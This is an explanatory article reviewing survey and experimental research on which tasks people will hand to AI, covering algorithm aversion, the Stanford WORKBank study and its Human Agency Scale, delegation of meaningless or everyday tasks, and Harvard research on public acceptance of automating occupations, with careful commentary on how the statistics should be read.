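# Why people accept AI for routine work and withhold moral decisions from it: the survey and experimental evidence

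## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns from data and then makes predictions or decisions. Psychologists, economists and polling organisations study which tasks people would hand to AI and why. Writers often summarise this research by saying that people accept AI for low-risk, repetitive work but refuse to let it make moral decisions. A moral decision here is a choice that distributes harm or benefit among other people and has no purely technical answer, such as which of two patients gets the last intensive care bed. Many writers add that people refuse because they cannot see how the system reaches its conclusions, and that they would change their minds if it explained its reasons.

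This bundles together three claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

The routine-work claim is that people accept AI for repetitive tasks in which a mistake does little harm. Testing it requires asking people about many tasks, dull and interesting, safe and risky, and checking whether acceptance is higher for the dull, safe ones. Surveys of workers about their own jobs suit this well. People often make the much stronger claim that AI is accepted only for routine work. A single kind of difficult or risky work that most people would happily give to AI is enough to refute that version.

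The moral claim is that people refuse to let AI make moral decisions. Hüholt and Szech (2026) write in *Trusting machines with morality* that the prevailing view among researchers is that people are generally averse to AI in moral contexts. The claim can be tested by comparing how people judge the same moral decision when a human makes it and when a machine does, as the best-known experiments on machine morality do. It can also be tested by comparing how people judge a moral decision and a non-moral one with the same stakes.

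According to the explanation claim, people refuse to let AI make moral decisions because they don't understand the system, so an explanation would lift the refusal. A poll can't establish this. Someone may tick "I don't understand how it works", but people are often wrong about their own reasons. The proper test gives an explanation to some people, withholds it from others and compares their choices. Some people may instead refuse out of moral repugnance, the judgement that a use of AI is wrong in itself however well it works, and it's hard to see how explaining the system would change their minds.

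### Hiring, and four features that vary together

In December 2022, Pew Research Center (2023) surveyed 11,004 U.S. adults about AI at work. Respondents opposed letting AI make final hiring decisions by 71% to 7%. Fewer (41%) opposed having AI review job applications, while 28% were in favour and 30% were unsure, according to TechRepublic's *66% of Americans Would Not Want AI to Help Make Hiring Decisions*.

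This result alone doesn't show that people accept AI for sorting but not for deciding. Opponents outnumbered supporters even for the sorting, and at least four things change between reviewing applications and making the final choice.

1. Repetition. A recruiter may read several hundred applications for one post, and picks the winner once.
2. The harm an error does. A bad final choice costs a finalist the job and leaves the employer with the wrong person for years. A bad sift also harms someone, though that person may never find out.
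3. Moral content. Checking that an applicant holds a driving licence has a technical answer. Choosing between a steady candidate and one who deserves a second chance does not.
4. Who decides. An AI that reviews applications can leave the decision to a person. An AI that makes the final decision cannot.

The 30-point gap reflects all four features together, and the two percentages don't show how much each contributes. Repetitiveness alone also doesn't seem to be enough to make people accept AI for a task. In August 2026 the polling company YouGov found that 64% of Britons reject the use of AI to filter job applications, which is about as repetitive as office work gets, according to TechRadar's *Workers are hitting back at employer plans to use AI*. The poll differs from Pew's in country, year and wording, so the two figures don't establish a trend. One plausible explanation for the opposition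 is that people take "filter" to mean that a machine rejects applicants before anyone has read their forms.

Academic writing also conflates these features. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) attributes people's reluctance to the gravity of the consequences, the rarity of moral dilemmas (which leaves AI without precedents), and doubts that AI can reason morally. Only the last is specific to morality, because a rare and grave engineering fault would also raise the other two worries.

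Researchers can separate the effects of these features by looking at cases where they don't occur together. A bank that rules on thousands of loan applications a day makes moral decisions that are repetitive. Reading an X-ray for a fracture is a high-stakes decision, meaning that an error can seriously harm someone, but whether the bone is broken is a question of fact. Deciding which of two colleagues gets the desk by the window is a moral decision by the definition above, but the stakes are very low. If people let AI read the X-ray but not assign the desk, moral content would explain their choice. The reverse choice would be explained by the stakes.

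### Automation and augmentation

Researchers distinguish automation, in which AI does the whole task in a person's place, from augmentation, in which AI helps a person who still does the task or makes the decision. Delegation means handing a task or decision to another person or to an AI system. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) point out in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* that delegating an entire task differs from taking advice, because the system may also plan and act on the user's behalf. Much of the older research is about taking advice.

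Small differences in wording affect whether respondents imagine a human checking the AI's work. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) asked people to rate a list of AI uses. The item on hiring specifies "without human review", but the item on diagnosing mental health conditions has no such phrase. One respondent may therefore imagine a psychiatrist checking the result while another imagines no psychiatrist, so they would be rating different uses.

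Better designs ask respondents to make the choice themselves. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) describes Pew's 2026 survey on medicine, which separated AI working on its own from AI working with human review. Human review is one kind of human oversight, which lets a person check, reject or stop what an AI system does. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) reports a study in which people chose the best way to make decisions such as loans, hiring, medical diagnosis and prisoner release from a set of options.

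Questions about "AI" that don't name a task are the least useful. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro note in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the same person may welcome software that assists surgeons but refuse to ride in a driverless car.

### Algorithm aversion and its dependence on the task

Algorithm aversion is a preference for a human judge or adviser over an algorithm even when the algorithm performs as well or better. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) introduced the term well before today's AI systems and reported five studies of it.

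In Study 1, 361 people acted as admissions officers at a business school. They received eight facts about each real past applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast how well that applicant had done relative to classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts. Before the main task, one group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how far off they were, another saw the model's 15 forecasts and their errors, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more applicants, earning one dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the actual result.

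The model's forecasts earned $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own. Yet people who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, chose it less often than people who had not. Across the five studies, the 741 people who saw both the model and a human perform were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 610 of them had seen it do better. Seeing the model err lowered people's confidence in it, but seeing a human make larger errors did not reliably lower their confidence in the human.

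This finding is narrower than it is often taken to be. Logg (2019), who studies the opposite tendency, "algorithm appreciation", notes that the paper is about what happens after people see an algorithm err, though others cite it as evidence of how often people use algorithms at all. The finding also concerns forecasts, which turn out right or wrong. Moral decisions often have no agreed score on which an algorithm could do "as well or better", so it may be impossible to say whether refusing to let an algorithm make them counts as algorithm aversion in the strict sense.

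The reluctance also varies with the task. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann examine when and why it appears in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019), and their summary for managers, *Let the Machine Decide* (2019), covers six experiments with more than 56,000 participants. People trusted algorithms more for tasks they saw as objective, or based on measurable facts, than for tasks they saw as subjective, or open to interpretation and reliant on opinion or intuition. They rated algorithms above human experts for analysing data and giving directions, but below them for hiring employees and recommending romantic partners.

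Castelo and colleagues used real advertisements in one of their experiments. For dating advice, 2.1% of viewers clicked when the adviser was human and 0.5% when it was an algorithm. For financial advice, the rates were 1.8% and 1.6%. The researchers also found that people relied on algorithms less when more was at stake.

How objective a task seems depends partly on its description. In another experiment, participants could rely on an algorithm to predict a stock index. Some read that prices follow numerical indicators, and others read that prices follow feelings and intuition. Although the prediction was the same, measured reliance was 0.41 under the numerical description and 0.22 under the emotional one. The gap nearly closed when participants had also read that algorithms can compose music and recognise emotions.

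This result is awkward for the moral claim. Choosing a date is subjective, but it doesn't distribute harm and benefit among other people the way a triage decision does. Someone may refuse an AI hiring manager because they feel that judging character takes intuition, not because they object morally. A study that compares moral with non-moral tasks without matching them for subjectivity will mix up these two reasons.

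### Explainable AI

Explainable AI means AI systems built or supplemented so that people can see reasons for their outputs. For example, a lender could use a points scheme simple enough for an applicant to add up by hand, or keep a complex model and add a second program that lists the factors that most affected the score. The list only approximates what the complex model did, so it can mislead.

Dietvorst and colleagues thought transparency could reduce the reluctance or increase it, because people might feel more comfortable with an algorithm they can inspect or might see more clearly that it will err. Their own participants learned more about the model and used it less, but they learned only its track record and were given no explanations. Hüholt and Szech, reviewing earlier work, write that transparency and a "human in the loop" can each reduce the aversion to AI in moral matters. A good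 test has to examine these two remedies separately, because adding a human changes who decides, and people may welcome that without caring about the explanation.

### How to read the numbers

Most of the experiments use rating scales. A permissibility rating, for example, records how acceptable respondents say it is for a human or a machine to make a decision, perhaps from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). An average near the middle can mean that everybody was lukewarm or that half were strongly for and half strongly against. The standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the average, helps to distinguish these cases. Polls usually report percentages instead, and the share of people who took no side matters. In Pew's 71% to 7% split, that share was 22%.

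In a between-subjects design, such as the admissions study with its four groups, different people get different versions of the question. Because people are assigned to groups at random, the groups start out alike on average, and a large difference in their answers must come from what the researchers varied. In a within-subjects design, each person responds to several versions. Wheeler and colleagues had 289 U.S. adults rate nine scenarios each, one from each of nine areas of life such as travel, health and personal finance. This design removes the noise that comes from some people liking AI more than others. But respondents also see the contrast, so someone who rates a human judge and then a machine judge can guess what the researchers are testing.

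Cohen's d expresses the size of a difference in a way that doesn't depend on the scale:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

The effect size d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by their pooled standard deviation. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In Study 1 of the admissions experiments, people rated their confidence in the model from 1 to 5. The control group averaged 3.04 (standard deviation 0.86), and the group that had watched the model averaged 2.49 (0.71). The difference is 0.55 and the pooled standard deviation about 0.79, so d is about 0.7. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the control group would have more confidence in the model than a random person from the other group about 69 times in 100. In Study 3a, where the task was to rank U.S. states by airline passengers, the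 corresponding averages were 3.40 and 3.34, so d was about 0.07, which is close to zero.

When the same people supply both averages, some researchers divide the difference between the averages by the standard deviation of each person's difference across participants, which gives a different effect size. For the model's and participants' forecasting errors in Study 1, one method gives about 0.8 and the other about 0.6. Statistical significance instead concerns how easily chance could have produced a difference, and with tens of thousands of participants even a trivial difference will be significant.

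The last thing to check is whether respondents were giving an opinion, predicting their own behaviour, or acting. Judging whether employers should use AI is an opinion about other people's conduct. TechRepublic's figure of 66% who would not want to apply for a job if AI helped make the hiring decision is a prediction about their own. Clicking an advertisement or staking a bonus is behaviour. These measures differ often enough to matter. Hüholt and Szech cite the finding that people approve of driverless cars programmed to sacrifice their passengers to save others, but would rather not ride in one. In the admissions and airline studies, participants who had seen the model perform were about equally confident in the model and in the human, but mostly bet on the human.

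People may choose differently when a choice is real than when it is hypothetical. Hüholt and Szech compared the two in one of their experiments. Participants had to choose between two charitable donations that would help different numbers of children, or pass the choice on to a delegate. The researchers would pay out one in ten donations for half of the participants and none for the rest.

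## Which tasks workers want to hand over

Workers know which parts of their jobs are dull, so their answers are the natural first test of the claim that people accept AI for routine work. Much of the recent research builds on WORKBank, a database that a Stanford University team assembled in 2025. To build it, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 U.S. workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks from their own jobs. They also asked 52 AI experts how well AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out multi-step tasks using other software, could already do the same tasks.

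### How the Stanford team put the question

The tasks come from O*NET, the U.S. Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, which breaks every job into short task descriptions. The researchers used a language model to discard jobs and tasks that a person can't do at a computer, which left 2,131 tasks in 287 occupations. Between January and May 2025 they recruited 1,678 people through the online platforms Prolific, Upwork and LinkedIn. They kept only the occupations with at least ten participants.

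Participants first talked about their work in a short recorded interview. They then saw tasks from their own occupation and skipped any they had never done. For each remaining task, they rated how worried they would be about losing their job if an AI could do it, and how much they enjoyed doing it, leaving salary aside. The researchers then asked the main question: supposing an AI system could do the task for them completely, "how much do you want it to do it for you?" The possible answers were 1 (not at all), 2 (slightly), 3 (moderately), 4 (a lot) and 5 (entirely).

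The order of the questions should, if anything, lower the ratings, because people have just thought about what they would lose. The main WORKBank question asks workers to assume that the AI can do the task, so those who take it literally set aside the fear that it will make mistakes. A low rating from them then mostly means that they want to keep the task. The claim about routine work is partly about the harm that mistakes do, so this question tests only part of it.

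### What workers did and didn't want automated

Shao and colleagues count a task as one where workers have a positive attitude to automation if the workers' average rating is above 3, and 46.1% of the tasks met that cutoff. The share depends on the cutoff, because 3 on this scale means "moderately" and someone who answers 2 still wants the AI to do a little. Only 7.11% of tasks averaged 4 or more and 6.16% averaged 2 or less, so nearly 87% lay in between.

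The tasks workers most want to hand over are mostly routine clerical work, as the stereotype suggests. Tax preparers gave an average rating of 5.00 to scheduling appointments with clients, payroll clerks gave 4.60 to recording pay adjustments that correct earlier errors, and data entry workers gave 4.33 to storing completed documents. But some of the highest-rated tasks are dull without being low-risk. Emergency dispatchers gave 4.67 to maintaining files that include the lists of staff to call out in an emergency, where an error could lead to a death. Computer and information research scientists gave 4.17 to approving and adjusting operational budgets, which isn't clerical work.

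The bottom of the ranking fits this pattern less well, because it includes tasks that most outsiders would call repetitive and fairly harmless. Travel clerks gave only 1.50 to having AI trace lost baggage, librarians gave 1.67 to having it catalogue books, and graphic designers gave 1.67 to having it key information into a computer to create layouts. As one would expect, editors also didn't want AI to write their stories (1.60), and graphic designers didn't want it to create their designs (1.78).

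The position of any single task deserves little weight, though, because few people rated each one. The survey produced 7,016 ratings, which is at most about eight per task on average, and some tasks had far fewer. An average of 4.67, for example, could come from three people answering 5, 5 and 4.

Shao and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in ratings comes from the task itself. They fitted a statistical model that allowed for each worker's age, income, attitudes to AI and other traits, and then split the remaining variance into a part between tasks (0.066) and a part that tasks don't explain (1.254):

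share due to the task = 0.066 / (0.066 + 1.254) = 0.05

Differences between tasks accounted for only about 5% of the remaining variation in ratings. Two workers' ratings of the same task usually differ far more than the average ratings of two tasks do. An average of eight ratings has a standard error of about 0.4, while the real spread between tasks is only about 0.26. The researchers repeated the analysis on 238 tasks where workers agreed with one another and the average was far from the overall mean, and the share rose to about 40%. But selecting tasks this way raises the share by construction, so the higher figure doesn't show that the ranking of tasks is reliable. The tasks do differ, but a claim such as "workers want AI to do X" usually leaves out a lot of disagreement among the workers who do X.

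### Why they wanted it

Participants who answered 3 or more could choose from a list of reasons for wanting automation. The most common was "freeing up time for higher-value work", chosen in 69.38% of these responses. Repetitiveness and better quality of work were each chosen in 46.6%, and stress in 25.5%. The other two options were the task's complexity or difficulty and the ability to handle more output.

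PPC Land's *Workers seek AI automation for low value repetitive tasks study finds* says workers "overwhelmingly" want AI for repetitive and tedious tasks rather than creative or strategic ones. That overstates the figures, since more than half of the favourable responses did not include repetitiveness as a reason. The researchers also showed the list of reasons only to workers who were open to automation, so it is unknown how many of those who refused also found their task repetitive. If the travel clerks who wanted to keep tracing baggage find it as repetitive as the payroll clerks find their corrections, repetitiveness doesn't explain why the two groups answered differently.

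Everyone answered two other questions, so those answers allow a fairer comparison. The more workers enjoyed a task, the less they wanted AI to do it (a rank correlation of −0.28, on a scale from −1 to 1). They also wanted it less the more they feared for their job (−0.22). Both correlations are modest.

The differences between sectors also count against the idea that people accept AI only for routine work. PPC Land reports that the share of tasks with positive ratings was 53.8% in computing and mathematics, 51.1% in management, 48.4% in business and finance, and 17.1% in arts, design and media. Managers, whose jobs aren't especially menial, were about as willing as programmers. The artists' reluctance seems to concern authorship more than risk. One art director told the interviewers that AI should make the workflow less tedious but do "no content creation."

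### The Human Agency Scale

Shao and colleagues didn't want to reduce the matter to a yes or no on automation, so they devised the Human Agency Scale, which has five levels:

- H1: the AI agent handles the task entirely on its own.
- H2: the agent needs minimal human input.
- H3: the agent and the human form an equal partnership and do better together than either would alone.
- H4: the agent requires human input to complete the task.
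- H5: the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement.

The researchers class H1 and H2 as automation and H3 to H5 as augmentation. H3 was the most common level in 47 of the 104 occupations (45.2%), and H5 was the most common only for editors.

The 45.2% figure for equal partnership with AI is a share of occupations, not workers. The 35.6% figure for human oversight at critical junctures almost certainly is too, since 37 out of 104 occupations is 35.6%. Stanford University's news summary, *What workers really want from AI*, reports both as shares of respondents who wanted these arrangements.

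The word "desired" can also mislead. To place a task on the scale, workers imagined that AI assisted with it and rated how much collaboration "would be needed" to complete it effectively, which is a judgement about what the work requires. A worker who thinks AI is unreliable may choose H4 for a task they would love to be rid of. Undecided people also tend to choose the middle of a scale, which here is H3.

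Experts answered the same question and chose the same level of human involvement as workers for 26.9% of tasks. Workers chose a higher level than experts for 47.5% of tasks and a lower one for about a quarter. On 16.4% of tasks, the workers' level was two steps above the experts', according to the Stanford SALT Lab's project website, *Future of Work with AI Agents*. Financial examiners, who check that banks follow the rules, mostly chose H4 for their own tasks, while experts mostly chose H1. Aerospace engineers mostly chose H3, while experts mostly chose H5.

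Workers may know something about their jobs that the experts don't, such as how often unusual cases come up. They may also be protecting their jobs or underrating the software, and the ratings can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Four zones of desire and capability

Shao and colleagues plotted workers' desire to automate each task against how capable experts rated current AI at it. The two are nearly unrelated (rank correlation 0.17). Splitting each axis into high and low gives four zones.

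| Zone | Workers' desire | AI capability | Share of tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation "Green Light" | High | High | 43.13% | Scheduling appointments with clients |
| Automation "Red Light" | Low | High | 31.64% | Preparing meeting agendas |
| R&D Opportunity | High | Low | 12.68% | Creating production schedules |
| Low Priority | Low | Low | 12.56% | Writing creative content |

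The Stanford study classifies production schedules as an R&D Opportunity task. It lists agendas and creative content as examples of the two low-desire zones without saying which zone each belongs to. A language model could easily draft an agenda in 2025, which suggests that agendas belong in the Red Light Zone, and creative content is more likely than agendas to be Low Priority. Scheduling appointments is the tax preparers' top-rated task, and booking software has existed for decades.

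The two high-desire zones contain 55.8% of tasks, but only 46.1% of tasks have a positive rating. The map's cutoff for high desire must therefore be lower, and it probably includes tasks that averaged exactly 3. This slight difference in the cutoff changes whether about one task in ten counts as something workers want to hand over.

The capability axis is also uncertain. At least two experts rated each task, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.539, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions. The experts rated the systems of early 2025, and Shao and colleagues expected the map to shift as AI improved.

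The team then matched AI start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator to the tasks they serve, and found 41.0% of the matches in the two low-desire zones. Stanford University reports this as 41% of tasks, but it is a share of matches. The paper's figures put 44.2% of tasks in those zones, so the start-ups are spread across the zones much as the tasks are. Investors seem to pay little attention to what workers want, but they don't systematically choose tasks that workers don't want to hand over.

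### The 45% who distrust AI

Stanford University also reports that "45% expressed doubts about the accuracy and reliability of AI systems". In the paper, that figure is a share of a much smaller group than the full survey sample.

During the interview, the researchers asked an open question, "How do you envision using AI in your daily work?" They used a language model to sort the transcripts by topic. Some 28.0% of participants voiced a fear, a concern or a negative feeling. Within that group, 45.0% distrusted AI's accuracy, capability or reliability, 23.0% feared that AI would replace them, and 16.3% missed human qualities in AI. As a share of everyone:

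0.28 × 0.45 = 0.126

About 12.6% of respondents, or roughly 190 people, cited a lack of trust. About 6.4% cited fear of replacement, and about 4.6% cited missing human qualities.

The true share of workers who doubt AI is probably higher than 12.6%. Nobody asked participants directly whether they trusted AI, and some may have had doubts they didn't mention when asked how they would like to use it. The 45% figure describes only the concerns of worried participants, so it can't be applied to the whole workforce.

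### Whether WORKBank measures stakes or moral weight

The headline results can't show whether workers keep high-stakes or moral work for themselves. Only people who were open to automation gave reasons for wanting it, and none of the six options they could choose from was about risk, for example that a mistake would do little harm.

Elsewhere in the questionnaire, the researchers asked workers to rate how much each task requires "dealing with uncertainty or making high-stake decisions". This question doesn't measure stakes separately from uncertainty. Someone who checks a drug dose against a chart faces high stakes and little uncertainty, while someone who guesses which headline will get more clicks faces low stakes and a lot of uncertainty.

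Moral weight appears only in a list of reasons for needing collaboration, which workers saw only if they had said that the task needed at least moderate collaboration. One option was that the task has "ethical, sensitive, or subjective aspects", which a designer might tick because the work involves taste. Another was that the task involves high-stakes decisions "which I would like to control". These options are the closest the study comes to the moral claim, and the paper doesn't tally how often workers ticked either one. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) reuses both statements in prompts that tell a language model to answer as a worker would, and the model's answers will be just as hard to interpret.

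One published result bears on stakes. The researchers compared four features of tasks across the levels of the Human Agency Scale: physical action, uncertainty or high stakes, domain expertise, and interpersonal communication. Interpersonal communication distinguished H5 tasks in the workers' ratings, while both interpersonal communication and domain expertise did in the experts' ratings. If high stakes were the main reason for wanting a human involved, that feature should have stood out, but it didn't. The evidence is weak, because the question was muddled and few tasks are at H5.

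WORKBank covers people who make decisions about others, including financial managers, lawyers and officials who interview applicants for government programmes. But a single job can contain both a moral decision and the paperwork around it. Compliance officers rated their desire to automate preparing the letters that tell people about licensing decisions at 4.25. That shows they would hand over the letters, but not whether they would hand over the decisions themselves. The SALT Lab released the data in July 2025, so researchers could compare workers' desire for automation with the stakes of each task without running a new survey.

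### Tasks that feel pointless

In a smaller study, *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) examined how purposeful workers find their tasks, which WORKBank leaves out. They drew on the anthropologist David Graeber's idea of "bullshit jobs", which the people who do them privately consider pointless. They applied it to tasks because one job can include both pointless and purposeful ones. One nurse found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful and recording vital signs less so. Surveys that ask the public about whole occupations can't show that difference.

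The researchers recruited 202 U.S. workers who knew their tasks well and collected 620 ratings of 171 O*NET tasks. Workers rated five statements about each task:

1. It feels pointless.
2. Nothing important would change if they stopped doing it.
3. It doesn't contribute to the organisation's goals.
4. They would be embarrassed to explain it to an outsider.
5. They do it only to satisfy bureaucracy or appearances.

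The answers to the different items were correlated strongly enough to combine into a single score for meaninglessness (Cronbach's alpha of 0.877, where 1 is perfect consistency). The researchers then asked the same workers WORKBank's question about automation.

When workers rated a task one standard deviation more meaningless, their desire to automate it was 0.39 points higher on the five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.48). They also thought AI would need less of their collaboration on such tasks, by 0.216 points. For the tasks they found most meaningless, workers wanted an AI agent to be fast, simple, practical and decisive, and cared less whether it was explainable. They still wanted it to be polite.

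Ghia and colleagues' statistical model includes each task as a fixed effect, which removes the average differences between tasks, so the 0.39 comes from comparing workers who rate the same task. A clerk who finds a form pointless wants AI to fill it in more than a colleague who thinks the form matters. This finding is as much about people as about tasks, which fits WORKBank's 5% but differs slightly from the paper's conclusion that meaningless tasks are natural candidates for delegation. Each worker also rated the task's meaninglessness and their wish to delegate it in one sitting, so a bad week at work could have raised both ratings.

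Tasks that workers find meaningless can still have high stakes. Workers rated processing loan applications among the most meaningless tasks, along with preparing and reviewing legal documents. The thousandth loan application is tedious to the clerk, but it may decide whether the applicant can buy a house. If workers most want to hand over the tasks that bore them, they will hand over some decisions with serious consequences for other people, and their boredom makes those consequences easy to miss.

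### Delegation outside work

Wheeler and colleagues extended the question from jobs to everyday life. Between April and July 2026, they asked participants about 45 uses of AI, five in each of nine areas, ranging from restaurant recommendations to support for someone in emotional distress. As in WORKBank, they told participants to suppose that an AI could do the task completely, then asked how much of it they would want the AI to do, on a scale from 0 ("none") to 4 ("the entire amount").

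Travel had the highest average, 2.40, followed by communication at 2.37. Medicine and physical health averaged 1.95, creative work 1.93 and mental health 1.51. In mental health, 31.8% of answers were "none", compared with 10.4% in travel. Trust in an AI agent was also lower for mental health than for travel, with means of 2.49 and 3.32 on a scale from 1 to 5. Across all areas, mean trust was 3.02 for an AI agent, 3.41 for a human worker and 3.43 for a human and an AI working together.

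The middling average for personal finance (2.07) obscures a split between people who want an AI to run their money and people who don't want it involved at all. Personal finance had the second-highest share of "none" answers (18.7%) and the third-highest share of "the entire amount" (17.0%).

Travellers put travel at the top, an area whose five uses included tracking a lost bag, while the travel clerks in WORKBank put tracing baggage last. The surveys use different questions and scales, and Wheeler and colleagues had too few answers to compare single uses. Still, the contrast makes sense, because a lost bag is a nuisance to the traveller, but finding it is the part of the clerk's job where they help someone. Outsiders may therefore misjudge which jobs are drudgery. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) makes the same point about physical work, which WORKBank doesn't cover. It cites a study in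 which assembly workers valued some of the physical and social sides of their work and wanted relief from rushing and safety problems.

The researchers also tested which ratings predict a wish for automation when the others are held constant. Trust was the strongest predictor, and a one-point rise in trust went with a rise of 0.47 in desired automation. Respondents who had already used AI for the task or expected to save money also wanted more automation, while those who feared that life would become less fulfilling wanted less. The task's effect on the wellbeing of people the respondent cares about made no detectable difference (−0.019, standard error 0.022).

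That last result is poor evidence for or against the moral claim, although it appears to count against it. The question concerns friends and family, whereas a moral decision may distribute harm among strangers. And if people trust AI less with tasks that matter to others, a task's importance to others has its effect through trust, so a model that holds trust constant will hide that effect.

#### Keeping the final say

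Wheeler and colleagues also asked everyone who wanted at least some automation how the AI should do the task. They conclude that people often want "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a human keeps authority over the decisions that matter. One participant wanted an AI to adjust health routines "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Another wanted it to find appointment times and ask before confirming one. Experiments on moral decisions have also found a desire for bounded autonomy.

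The quotations suggest more strongly than the counts do that workers want to keep the final say. Among the 2,156 answers that the researchers could classify, workers wanted the AI to help or work alongside them in 66.2%, to carry out the task itself in 48.0%, and both in 25.6%. Workers explicitly kept the right to review, approve or override in only 8.8%. The wish may be more common than that, because many people would take their own final say for granted and not mention it.

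An even smaller group, 3.3%, asked for sources, evidence, reasoning or proof that the AI had done what it was told. This might suggest that lack of explanation is not the main thing holding people back, but the people who refused automation altogether, whose reasons matter most here, never saw the question.

The kind of help people wanted varied with the task. For appointment scheduling, 76.8% of answers asked the AI to act on its own, while for emotional distress, 91.9% asked for support or collaboration. Distress is less routine, more serious and more personal than scheduling, and the study can't show which of these differences mattered.

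### How far the samples generalise

Wheeler and colleagues included only people who had used AI before. Of these participants, 61.9% had a positive or very positive attitude to AI, 88.2% called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it, and 54% used a language model at least daily. By contrast, half of U.S. adults in a 2025 Pew survey cited in the study were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The study's ratings, such as a mean trust of 3.32 for travel, are therefore probably higher than a survey of all adults would find.

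The ranking of areas may apply better to people outside the sample, because each participant rated all nine, which largely cancels out general enthusiasm for AI. But the sample doesn't include people who avoid AI, and their ranking could differ if, for example, they worry more about a wrong booking than about a chatbot offering sympathy.

The sample is also small. With 289 participants, a percentage for one area would have a margin of error of up to about six points even if the sample were random. Each of the 45 uses had only about 58 raters, which raises the margin to about 13 points. Recruiting more people through the same channels would shrink these margins but not reduce the bias towards AI users.

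WORKBank is larger, and its mix of sectors resembles that of the U.S. workforce, but its participants were younger than average and came mostly from online platforms. They all worked in jobs that involve a computer, which leaves out workers such as roofers and care workers. Shao and colleagues add that some participants may have hidden their real views because they worried about their jobs or feared surveillance.

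All three surveys measure what people say they want from an AI that is assumed to be able to do the task. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) notes that such studies don't examine what happens once workers must live with a deployed system and its lines of authority and accountability. It also describes workshops with 54 knowledge workers from seven industries, who often expected AI to do menial work under human review and worried about losing their skills. Their views match the broad pattern in WORKBank, and they had time to discuss the question, but 54 volunteers can't show how common those views are.

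## Which occupations the public would let AI take

Workers know their own jobs but may also want to protect them. Members of the public have less to lose when any one job is automated, and as customers, patients and voters they can refuse an automated service. In October 2025 Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School released *Performance or Principle*, a working paper based on a survey of 2,357 U.S. adults about 940 occupations. They matched the sample to census demographics, according to the abstract in Market Designer's *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026).

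Friis and Riley distinguish two kinds of opposition to AI. Performance-based resistance is opposition to AI because it is inaccurate, unreliable, slow or expensive, so it should fade as the technology improves. An example is refusing to let AI drive a school bus until it crashes less often than human drivers. Principle-based resistance persists however good the technology gets, as when someone wouldn't want a machine to conduct their mother's funeral even if it made no mistakes.

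Moral repugnance is the belief behind principle-based resistance. Downes, Cranefield and Wu (2026) point out in *Morally Repugnant AI?* that economists and sociologists have long used the idea to explain why some trades, such as the sale of organs, stay taboo even though they could be profitable.

### From 30% to 58% of occupations

Each participant rated ten occupations chosen at random, which produced 23,570 ratings, or about 25 per occupation. For each occupation, participants read the O*NET title and a standard description, then rated whether AI, given its current capabilities, should assist workers with the core tasks (augmentation) and whether it should take those tasks over completely (automation). Friis and Riley then told them to imagine that AI could outperform humans in the core tasks "at a much lower cost", and asked again.

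Downes and colleagues found that, with AI as it was, most raters supported automation in 30.0% of occupations (95% confidence interval 27.1% to 33.0%), or about 280. With the better and cheaper AI, they supported it in 58.3% (55.1% to 61.5%), or about 550.

Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?* reports that 94% to 96% of respondents supported augmentation. The study's other headline figures count occupations, so this one probably means that most respondents supported augmentation in 94% to 96% of occupations.

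Friis and Riley conclude that for most occupations, resistance to AI comes from doubts about performance. Their figures support something weaker. At the start, 70.0% of occupations lacked majority support for automation. If no occupation lost its majority between the two scenarios, the share of these that gained one is:

(58.3 − 30.0) / 70.0 = 0.40

In 30% of occupations, most people were already willing to have the work automated. That share rose to 58% if the machine was both better and much cheaper than people, so majority support was gained in only two out of five of the occupations that had lacked it. Support may well have risen in many of the others without reaching half, which would count in Friis and Riley's favour.

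Counting majorities also hides how few people have to change their minds. Suppose that 40 out of 100 people support automating a job today and 55 would support it if the AI were better. The job would gain majority support, yet 45 of the 60 people who withheld their support would still withhold it. The Harvard result can therefore be consistent with *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, which seems to contradict it. In that paper, most participants did not oppose the uses of AI they were asked about, but most of those who did said that their view would stay the same even if AI proved beneficial. The people who can be persuaded are mostly in the middle, and a majority can form without any firm opponents changing their minds.

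The survey's confidence intervals are also too narrow because they reflect only the number of occupations and treat the verdict on each one as certain. With 25 raters, the margin of error on an occupation's level of support is about 20 percentage points, so an occupation at 55% in the survey could easily have minority support in the population. Such errors move some occupations above 50% and others below it. If support across occupations roughly follows a bell curve, the errors on balance pull both totals towards 50%, and the true rise would be somewhat larger than the measured one.

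The within-subjects design may bias the results in the other direction. Everyone rated the same job first with ordinary AI and then with excellent AI, and some people may have raised their second rating because they thought they were expected to.

### How Friis and Riley measured repugnance

Friis and Riley wrote a seven-item scale to measure principled objection directly. One item reads, "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines." Another is about feeling betrayed on learning that AI was used in the job. They averaged each person's answers into a score from 1 to 7, then averaged those scores for each occupation.

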